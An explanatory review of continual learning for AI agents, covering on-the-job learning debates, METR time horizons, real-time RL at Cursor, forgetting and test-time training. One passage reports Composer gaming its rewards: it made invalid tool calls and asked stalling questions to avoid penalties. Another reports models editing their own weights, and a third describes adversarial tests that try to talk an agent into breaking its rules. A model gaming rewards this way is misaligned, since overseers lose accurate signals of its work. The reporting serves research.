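1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
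2. Language models don't improve this way. Users can reword the instructions, but whatever a model picks up during a session is gone when the session ends.
3. Written summaries can't make up for this, because much of what people learn at work is tacit, meaning that they can't easily put it into words.
4. Models can therefore do many parts of an office job without being able to work as employees.

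Patel supports the third premise with an analogy. In it, a saxophone teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel also reports that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because compaction had removed the reason for it.

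The saxophone analogy is weaker than it seems, because the next student has never played, whereas a language model already has most of the skills that its notes refer to. Notes can also include examples as well as instructions. When Patel co-wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were poor at first but improved after he rewrote a whole paragraph himself. A harness could save that paragraph and load it into the next session, so the model would have the example again. This wouldn't work for a skill that depends on thousands of small corrections, as playing the saxophone may well do.

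Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on Patel's essay, accepted that learning on the job is very useful but doubted that the lack of it was the main obstacle for most tasks. In mid-2025, agents could not match what a human software engineer could do in three hours. Greenblatt thought this was usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. If he was right, agents should have become able to do much longer tasks before they could learn on the job.

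In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human-written data will take AI only so far, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. These agents would have one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. For example, a health assistant could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to what works. The assistant would need to remember the person and learn from the results, but it might not need to update its weights, because a file with months of sleep data and past advice might be enough.

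### Discovery and the limits of a larger context

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a reason why a file might not be enough. His argument concerns models trained to imitate people by predicting what they would write next. When such a model learns from its context, it does something like comparing explanations that its weights already allow it to consider. Byrnes thinks the right explanation in open-ended discovery is often far outside that range, so a larger context window doesn't help.

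Bayes' rule shows why this would be a hard limit. After seeing data D, the probability of a hypothesis h is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

If a hypothesis h has a starting probability P(h) of zero, its probability stays zero however much data arrives. More context adds to the data D but does not change the set of available hypotheses.

To predict what a learner will do after a month of study, a model would have to work out what that month taught them, which amounts to running the learning process itself. This counts against one possible reply, that a model could learn to imitate someone who is learning and so pick up new ideas as that person would. Byrnes also considers a program that collects new data and trains the model on it in a loop. He allows that this might work, but the learning would then come from the training program rather than from imitation.

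The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the idea of a fixed set of hypotheses. A language model can write out a chain of reasoning, run an experiment in code and combine familiar ideas into one that appears nowhere in its training data, so it's hard to say in advance what lies outside its range. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Frozen models can therefore make discoveries. Byrnes's argument is still plausible for discovery that goes on for years, where researchers invent concepts, build further concepts on them and eventually think in terms that nobody had at the start.

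A thought experiment supports the same point. If a model trained only on texts from before 1900 were given a modern physics library, most people would expect it to become a better physicist by training on the library than by reading it as a very long prompt. That expectation is an intuition, not a result, and the example involves far more new knowledge than most jobs do.

Lessons that depend on each other may also be a problem. With 300 notes in the context there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, and any pair might interact. For example, one note might give the build flag and another might describe a compiler for which that flag is harmful. Language models seem to be bad at keeping track of many connected facts in a prompt, and they have to work out the connections again on every call. An experienced engineer has turned most of these connections into habits and can build new lessons on them.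 The problem is less serious for jobs where the notes are mostly independent, because the model then needs only to find the right one.

### The case that context, notes and new versions are enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that he doubted continual learning was necessary, though he added that nobody knows yet. Patel asked him about it in an interview that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei replied that in-context learning falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and that the lack of human-style learning probably doesn't matter. Anthropic sells access to frozen models, so Amodei has an interest in this being true, but his argument can be checked on its merits.

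The first of its three parts is that a long enough context could hold everything an employee learns. A window of 15 million tokens would store 500 days of experience at 30,000 tokens a day, enough to get past the first day at almost any job. However, a coding agent that adds 2,000 tokens per decision cycle uses up 30,000 tokens in 15 cycles. At 500 cycles a day, it produces a million tokens and fills the whole window in 15 days. The 500-day figure therefore holds only if something first reduces each day to its lessons, which brings back the problem of choosing what to keep.

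Better notes are supposed to solve that problem. Patel's complaint that models lose everything after a session no longer applies to agents with memory files. Epoch AI also found that models from late 2026 learned more from their own notes on a board game than earlier models did. But Continual Learning Bench and similar tests, which mostly used older models, found modest and uneven gains.

Finally, developers replace their models so often that on-the-job learning may not have time to be useful. Mowshowitz asks what would happen to an agent's learning when "the model resets every two months". A new version can also improve on the last by more than most employees improve in the same time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months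 later, could complete about half of those that take about 12 hours.

But an upgrade mostly improves general skill. Although Opus 4.6 was better at programming than Opus 4.5, nobody had trained it on one customer's unusual build script. Without notes on the script, the agent would have to find the flag again. Upgrades and notes meet different needs, so the case for a frozen model depends on having both.

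### What a time horizon measures

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks by what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses expert estimates for some tasks.
2. An agent attempts each task in six independent runs.
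3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half.

With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 27 hours and an illustrative β of 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of 6.75 hours. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It does not show how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

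In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed.

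The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis.

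This growth refutes the claim that agents with frozen models can't do long tasks. It also can't come from the quantity of work alone, because METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. The parts of its long tasks have to depend on each other. In a typical one, debugging a complex system, each repair exposes a new fault that only somebody who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. An agent has to learn within such a task, and it can do so in context. Anthropic's new models also did long, connected work when they produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

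The trend also supports Greenblatt's side of the argument with Patel. Agents got past the three-hour mark without any breakthrough in on-the-job learning, so something else had been holding them back. This shows that an agent doesn't have to change its weights during the task. Training new weights beforehand may still be necessary, since each rise in the horizon came with a newly trained model.

METR's method can't show whether an agent improves over repeated tasks, because it deliberately removes that kind of improvement. The six runs are independent, so an agent that solves a problem in its first run starts the second with no knowledge of the solution. Time horizons compare the agent with people who know their profession but are also new to the project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. A regular member of the team might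 need much less time.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent passes a project if reviewers judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

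These projects are closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks, since a person, not an automatic check, judges success. But the freelancers generally start new to the client, working from the materials they are given, and the index does not test whether the tenth project for a client goes better than the first. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Its lack of months in the job can't explain most of those failures, because the human freelancers generally didn't have those months either.

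Agents do less well in tests inside companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though two ranked highest on its index of general capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The METR-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam converts scores on a general capability index into horizons, and he discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is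 hard to explain by conversion errors alone.

Patel would explain this by saying that real work depends on background knowledge that an agent never accumulates. METR makes a similar point about its human comparisons, noting that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a codebase. But internal work also has vaguer instructions than benchmarks, involves other people, and often has no automatic way to tell a good result from a bad one.

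Lack of judgement is a serious rival explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More experience might improve their judgement, or they might need better judgement before they can learn much from experience. An agent that can't tell a good evaluation from a useless one will write poor notes about how to design the next one. Greenblatt leaned towards the second view in his reply to Patel. He thought AI systems were worse than people at telling whether they had done something well, and that they learned less from each attempt.

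Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving an agent the background that an experienced employee has and measuring how much the gap shrinks. If the agent then does nearly as well as the employee, missing context was the problem. If it still fails, either something else is the cause or the employee's knowledge can't be fully conveyed in writing.

### The sixth month

An agent can do well on long tasks without improving, as the build flag example shows. Suppose the agent always finds the flag, but takes an hour each morning because it never saves it. After 100 mornings, it has spent 100 hours finding the same flag. In METR's terms, it has succeeded at a one-hour task 100 times, a perfect score. An agent that was less likely to find the flag but reliably remembered it would be more useful in that job.

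A better model wastes less time even if its memory is no better. If the next version finds the flag in three minutes, it spends five hours on the search over the same 100 mornings. An agent that forgets a fact loses only the time it takes to rediscover it, so general skill can partly substitute for memory. This may be why agents have come so far without much memory. But skill substitutes for memory only when the agent can find the fact again in the code or by experiment. It can't recover things that only past events could have taught the agent and that nobody wrote down, such as a client's dislike of a certain style or the reason a team abandoned an earlier design.

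Many jobs depend heavily on this second kind of knowledge, so Patel chose a test that requires it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well after six months as a human editor would. Benchmarks that measure learning directly are far from testing this, because their sequences typically last tens of problems rather than months. In a talk about Continual Learning Bench, Asawa complained that people in the field discuss how smart agents are rather than how much they learn.

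A proper test would have to separate learning from everything else that changes over six months. Researchers could do this by taking the gain that Continual Learning Bench measures and recalculating it every month against a fresh copy of the agent with the same model and harness. An agent that learns on the job should have a larger gain in the sixth month than in the first. Its raw score is not enough, because model upgrades can also raise it. Suppose an agent scores 60% in its first month and 75% in its sixth, after two model upgrades. If a fresh copy of the newest model scores 74% on the same assignments, six months of experience contributed one point and the upgrades contributed nearly all the rest.

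An employer might not care whether an agent improves through its own learning or through model upgrades. If upgrades arrive every few months and notes preserve the important facts, an agent could be better in its sixth month than its first with very little learning of its own. This depends on general progress staying fast and the job resembling what developers train for. It works less well for a company whose methods are unusual or secret, because developers can't train the next model on knowledge they don't have.

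A middle position is that weights need to change after deployment, but not on every cycle. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, took this view in a reply to Patel. In the scenario, developers add a round of training on recent data weekly and eventually daily, and a growing share of that data comes from real work. The co-author called the early version "janky", expected more elegant methods to follow, and gave even odds that flexible online learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years sooner than Patel's date.

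## Updating weights from deployment experience between sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. These updates are already more frequent than the daily ones predicted in *AI 2027*. Cursor announced the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

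In the notation used earlier, this kind of learning changes the weights θ and can leave the stored state s alone:

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_{n+1}, s_n)$$

The experience e is now a large batch from many sessions, not one action and its result.

### From an interaction to new weights

Composer's training runs in a loop of five steps.

1. Collect: software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. One round uses billions of tokens.
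2. Derive a training signal: Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
3. Update: reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. Cursor adjusts all of the model's weights, whereas many smaller systems train only a small added set.
4. Check: Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything.
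5. Redeploy: if the results are good, users get the new version and collection starts again.

At 50 milliseconds per cycle, Soar runs 360,000 cycles in five hours. If a coding agent adds 2,000 tokens per decision cycle, as in the earlier example, a billion tokens amount to half a million cycles, spread over many users. According to ZenML, Cursor's earlier Tab model needed 1.5 to 2 hours just to collect enough fresh data for its next training step.

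Faster computers would only partly shorten this delay. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and that it takes large batches to see progress. For example, if users approve of half of an agent's answers, Cursor would need about 5,000 rated answers from each version to detect a rise of two percentage points at two standard errors. Composer's reported gains are roughly this size. In tests that compared versions on live users, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these gains or whether further updates kept adding to them.

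Smaller systems update after much less experience. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a training step after every 16 samples from a personal agent, while the agent keeps answering requests. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trains a small model every night on that day's 30 tasks.

In all of these systems, the agent learns without having to decide to save anything, a property that Newell wanted and that memory files usually lack. But none of them makes a lesson usable on the next cycle, so the agent still relies on its context and notes until the next update.

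### Telling success from failure

A deployed agent rarely gets a clear score for its responses, so Wang and colleagues use a second model as a judge. The judge reads what followed each response, such as a user's reply or an error message. It then rates the response as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes the reward.

Some replies also explain what to do differently, as in "you should have checked the file first". The judge then writes a short hint, and the system adds it to the original prompt and recalculates the probability that the same model assigns to each word of its earlier response. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities. Votes are available for every scored response, while hints are rarer but contain more information, so the method uses both. Bad hints can make training unstable, so the system chooses hints that don't change the model's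 likely words much and caps the size of each correction.

Judging success is harder when users are polite. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated deployments of up to a year, mostly with an agent that shops for a user. Each night the agent trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the agent judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. In one version, a separate model that judged the work from users' reactions did no better, because it misclassified polite resignation as approval. Three of the five agents in that version collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night.

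A more cautious judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five agents performed similarly to agents trained on the true outcomes. They then declined, although their lessons were still correct, and by day 60 they were no better than agents that judged themselves. Kongsilp attributes this to having too few lessons. In a customer-service test, users couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request, and 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended strongly to end with worse results (rank correlation of −0.81). These experiments used small models and simulated users, but larger models can also mistake a user's thanks for evidence of success.

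Programmers can usually see whether code works, so Composer gets better feedback, but it still learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems by changing how it calculated rewards. The frequent updates spread these behaviors quickly but also let Cursor correct them quickly.

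### How training on one thing damages another

A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on something new, even a correct lesson, can change weights that its existing abilities need. The resulting loss of those abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

A toy network with three weights is enough to show it. The network multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1, 0), and it has learned that the input (1, 1, 0) should give 2:

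$$1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2$$

Suppose a linear model with weights (1, 1, 0) has learned that the input (1, 1, 0) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0, 1) should give 3, but it gives 1. The first and third weights both affect this answer, so training raises them equally until the weights are (2, 1, 1) and the answer is 3. But the old input now gives 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 2. Training didn't correct this error because the new data didn't include the old example.

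The weights (1, 1, 2) would have given both correct answers. One way to find such a solution is to practise the old fact along with the new one, which researchers call replay. Another is to change only the third weight, which the old fact doesn't use. Replay also works in real models, but the amount of old material to practise grows as the model learns more.

### Methods that reduce forgetting

Small adapters leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

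$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters are cheap to train and easy to remove. They can still cause severe forgetting, because the addition affects the model's answers to every input, including those it used to get right.

Sparse memory finetuning restricts changes to weights that other knowledge rarely uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters a memory layer of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each batch of new material, they score slot i by

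$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1}$$

where c is how often the batch uses a slot, N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 general batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, however often the new material uses it. A slot that only nine of them use has its share of the new batch's lookups multiplied by about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

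Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and measured how much worse it became at answering other questions. Sparse updates greatly reduced this decline, but they require a model with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already-trained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

Training on the model's own outputs reduces forgetting in a different way, by keeping the model closer to its starting point. There are often several ways to give a correct answer, and reinforcement learning picks among those the model already produces, while imitating a person's answers may push it towards wording it would almost never use. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, measured by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to answers on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement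 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that distance accounts for almost all the variation in forgetting in those experiments. The experiments used moderately sized models, and nobody has yet explained why moving further on a new task should damage performance on old ones.

This also clarifies what the method can't do. Kongsilp's agents trained on their own outputs and still collapsed when those outputs were failures.

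Self-distillation can train a model on its own outputs when there is an example of good work but no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question without help, and the teacher, which is given a worked example in its prompt, rates each token of that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so what the model learns in context becomes a lasting change in its weights.

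In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone, but as the teacher, with the matching example in its prompt, it solved all of them.

| Training method | New material | Loss of older abilities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 1,000 trivia facts | 89% of the score on other questions | Lin and colleagues |
| LoRA adapter | Same | 71% | Lin and colleagues |
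| Sparse memory finetuning | Same | 11% | Lin and colleagues |
| Imitating examples | Chemistry questions | 12.1 points, from an average of 65.5 on six tests | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Imitating examples, then retraining on general prompts | Same | 5.3 points | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Self-distillation | Same | 1.0 point | Shenfeld and colleagues |

The two sets of results aren't comparable, because the models, materials and tests differ. The averages can also hide specific losses. After self-distillation on chemistry, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while its programming score rose. An agent that follows instructions less reliably may be worse at its job even if its average score has hardly changed, so the checking step needs to test abilities separately. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) monitors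 each saved version of a model as its adapter accumulates training.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation with 3 billion parameters, but scored four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, points out that the method treats the teacher's answer as the complete goal, which favours learning new material over preserving the old.

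### Learning from a few sessions

Cursor can average over a huge number of users, but a company with one agent may see only a few dozen relevant cases. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether weight updates can work with so little data. CLaaS (continual learning as a service) runs behind an ordinary chat interface, so a developer can connect an existing harness by changing one line of code. It stores recent conversations, repeatedly samples from them to train an adapter, and loads the new adapter while the agent is running.

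The agent worked through 100 scenarios in which another model tried to talk it into breaking its rules and adapted as the agent improved. Without any learning, the agent kept to its rules 27.2% of the time. Adding examples from earlier scenarios to its prompt lowered this to 24.1%, while self-distillation raised it to 75.2%. With self-distillation, the agent also lost less of what it had learned from earlier scenarios, 4.2 points compared with 8.9 for in-context examples. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on these scenarios, so it is unclear whether the agent became worse at anything else.

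Storing conversations was important because the system could use each one in several updates. With one training method, results improved as the system kept conversations for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. By then the model had changed so much that its old conversations no longer reflected its current behaviour.

Wang and colleagues compared weight updates with a stronger alternative, the memory system Mem0. When three simulated users shared a model, weight updates took about 10 sessions to match their preferences, while Mem0 took about 15. When each user had a separate model, both took about 15. Weight updates therefore had a clear advantage only when users' lessons could reinforce each other. They also keep the prompt shorter, because the agent doesn't have to reload its lessons for every task.

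### Models that write their own training data

In the systems above, people decide how to turn experience into training examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), the model makes part of this decision. The method, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, and the system trains an adapter on that text. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that led to better answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

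The form of the training data mattered far more than exposing the weights to the facts. Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, and training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications that the model wrote before the outer loop gave 39.7%, and training on those it wrote after two rounds of the loop gave 47.0%. This was slightly better than the 46.3% from training on material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

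SEAL is far from being able to learn during deployment. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to train and evaluate a whole model. A round used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours if run one at a time. Each passage also came with ready-made questions, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as SEAL trained on new ones.

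Later work gives the model more control. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets it design the template for its self-edits instead of filling in a fixed one. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, address the forgetting. In their method, SCoL, the model chooses which of its layers to update, and the reward is

$$r = u - \lambda f$$

where u measures how well it learned the new passage, f how much it forgot of earlier ones, and λ how heavily forgetting counts. SCoL both learned and retained more than updating the model on each passage without this choice.

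By November 2026, a model could also change its weights without conventional training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a way to test changes. The model wrote code that edited its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit, leaving its weights unchanged. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or stopped working properly.

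This result is striking, but the model didn't learn the way a worker does. The edits targeted a fault that made it run out of tokens, in one case after repeating a sentence 549 times. The model became better at using its existing knowledge. Each session started from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), they do. The system keeps an edit if the edited model solves more unseen problems, and that model then writes the next edit.

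### Four kinds of change

Weight updates and prompt rewrites can each look better or worse depending on how the world changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on four patterns of change, mostly using the same 8-billion-parameter model. Two methods, ACE and GEPA, rewrite text in the prompt. Most of the others train weights, and one of these changes them only temporarily for each input.

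| What changes | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA learned finance quickly, then lost almost all of the gain |
| Individual facts | Monthly versions of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average without a matching loss on unchanged facts | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
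| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company reports | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Reinforcement learning and both prompt methods got worse on later years |
| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | Linked tasks in an email program | An ACE playbook and fine-tuning both helped | Success was close to zero on chains of ten tasks |

No method performed best in every setting, plausibly because each has a different weakness. Reinforcement learning can correct a changed fact when it has a reliable reward, but share prices are so noisy that rewards based on them often reinforce wrong reasoning. Self-distillation resists noise by keeping the model close to its previous version, which also makes outdated beliefs harder to replace.

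The study is less useful for directly comparing weight updates with text updates. In the email test, the playbook used a 32-billion-parameter model, while fine-tuning used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger agent's successes. On three-task chains, the playbook raised success from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised it from zero to 40.0%. The study's version of self-distillation also differs from Shenfeld and colleagues' method because its teacher is the model from the previous stage, without a worked example in the prompt. Its trouble with changed facts therefore doesn't show that the original method would struggle too. Finally, GEPA and ACE are only two ways of using text, and neither looks up dated facts in a separate store, the obvious way to handle a revised Wikipedia entry.

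### The build flag as training data

The build flag is an individual fact, and discovering it once provides very little training signal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail verdict, a single bit, as the weakest feedback a deployed agent gets. Suppose the agent took 60 actions before the build succeeded. Training on only the final success would reward clearing the cache and reinstalling the library along with adding the flag. A judge that scores each action, like the one in OpenClaw-RL, could do better by using the error messages from the failed builds.

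Training directly on a sentence about the flag might not help much either. In SEAL's tests, training on the original passage barely improved the answers. Lin and colleagues paraphrased each fact enough times to fill a batch of 64. The training system would have to generate similar variations of the sentence about the flag. It would also need examples of projects that build without the flag, or the agent might start adding it everywhere. As with Soar's learned rule, the agent would not notice if the build script were later repaired.

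Cursor's kind of training would probably not teach the model the flag. A session of 200,000 tokens is only 0.02% of a billion tokens, and other users' projects don't need this flag. A broader lesson, such as reading the build configuration before reinstalling anything, could recur across thousands of sessions. Pooled training suits lessons like that, and a memory file on one user's machine can't collect the evidence for them.

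Self-distillation could put knowledge of the flag into the model's weights. A copy of the model with a note about the flag in its prompt could teach a copy without the note. But someone or something has to write the note first, and the agent could simply read it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on news events, a model given the correct article answered 91% of questions fully correctly, compared with 89% for one that had learned the facts through self-distillation. Training would mean the agent no longer had to find the note each time, but until the next update, it could avoid losing the hour only by reading the note.

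## Updating weights while the model reads its input

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights as it reads its input, rather than in a later training run, so the output of a failed build can change the weights before the agent picks its next action. Among neural methods, this is the closest to how cognitive architectures learn on every cycle.

A model of this kind has two sorts of weights. Slow weights come from ordinary training and stay fixed in use. Fast weights, an idea from the 1980s, change with the input. After each token or block of tokens x, the model takes one step of gradient descent:

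$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W; x)$$

W is the fast weights, and η sets the step size. The loss ℓ measures the error on a task built from the input itself, such as predicting the next word, so it needs no human labels. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of change in W that increases this error fastest, so the update moves W in the opposite direction.

### One weight, two steps

The smallest possible learner has a single weight and answers a key k with W × k. Suppose the input pairs the key 1 with the target 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (Wk − v)k, where v is the target. Starting from W = 0 with η = 0.5:

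1. On the first reading, the answer is 0 and the gradient is −2, so W becomes 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. On the second reading, the answer is 1 and the gradient is −1, so W becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Each reading halves the remaining error. The learner stores only a weight that roughly reproduces the pair, not the pair itself. If the next input pairs the same key with 0, W drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and the learner loses much of what it learned from the first pair. Real systems have millions of fast weights and can store far more, but their capacity stays fixed while the input keeps growing.

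### Learning to predict the next token

Most language models are transformers. Their attention layers store a key and a value for every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them. This makes recall nearly lossless, but the work per token grows with the length of the input. A test-time training layer replaces this store with a small network that learns, as W did above, to predict each token's value from its key. The network's size is fixed, so the work per token stays constant.

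Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, dropped the keys and values and trained the fast weights directly on predicting the next token. Their model, TTT-E2E, attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens. About every 1,000 tokens, it updates some of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that hold much of a transformer's general knowledge, but only in the last quarter of the network. Each block there also has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned in training.

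The method depends on preparing the starting weights. During training, the model updates its weights on each text, and an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after those updates. Without this preparation, updates helped a toy model without attention only slightly, but with it the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and read the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. Not all of that advantage comes from learning during use, because TTT-E2E was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. The researchers attribute this early lead to its starting weights, which only have to suit the current block because later updates will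 adapt them to later text. The updates still matter on long inputs, where the same design without them did worst of all the methods compared.

TTT-E2E was very poor at exact recall. The researchers hid one of three kinds of string in a long text and asked for it back. At 128,000 tokens, full attention found 99%, 86% and 64% of the strings, and TTT-E2E found 6%, 5% and 3%. If the string can be anywhere, an 8,000-token window will contain it about 6% of the time, so the fast weights seem to have retained almost none of the strings that had left the window. The method compresses what it reads, which helps with the gist of a long text but loses the odd detail that doesn't fit it, such as an undocumented build flag.

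### Surprise and forgetting in Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the exercise of predicting values from keys but changed the update. Titans combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a separate memory network that learns as it reads:

$$W_t = (1 - a_t)\,W_{t-1} + m_t$$

$$m_t = b_t\,m_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The gradient measures surprise, since it is small when the memory already predicts the input well. The term m carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. In the one-weight example, with b = 0.5 and no forgetting, the second step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and W reaches the target of 2 after two readings. On a third reading, the carried-over surprise would push W past the target, which is one reason the model adjusts b to suit the input.

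Forgetting, at rate a, frees up room in the memory. At a constant rate of 0.01, about 37% of a stored weight would survive 100 updates and almost nothing would survive 1,000. Titans sets this rate from the input too, so it can keep a memory steady or clear it when the subject changes. In an ablation on long-context tasks, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without forgetting and to 87.1% without momentum.

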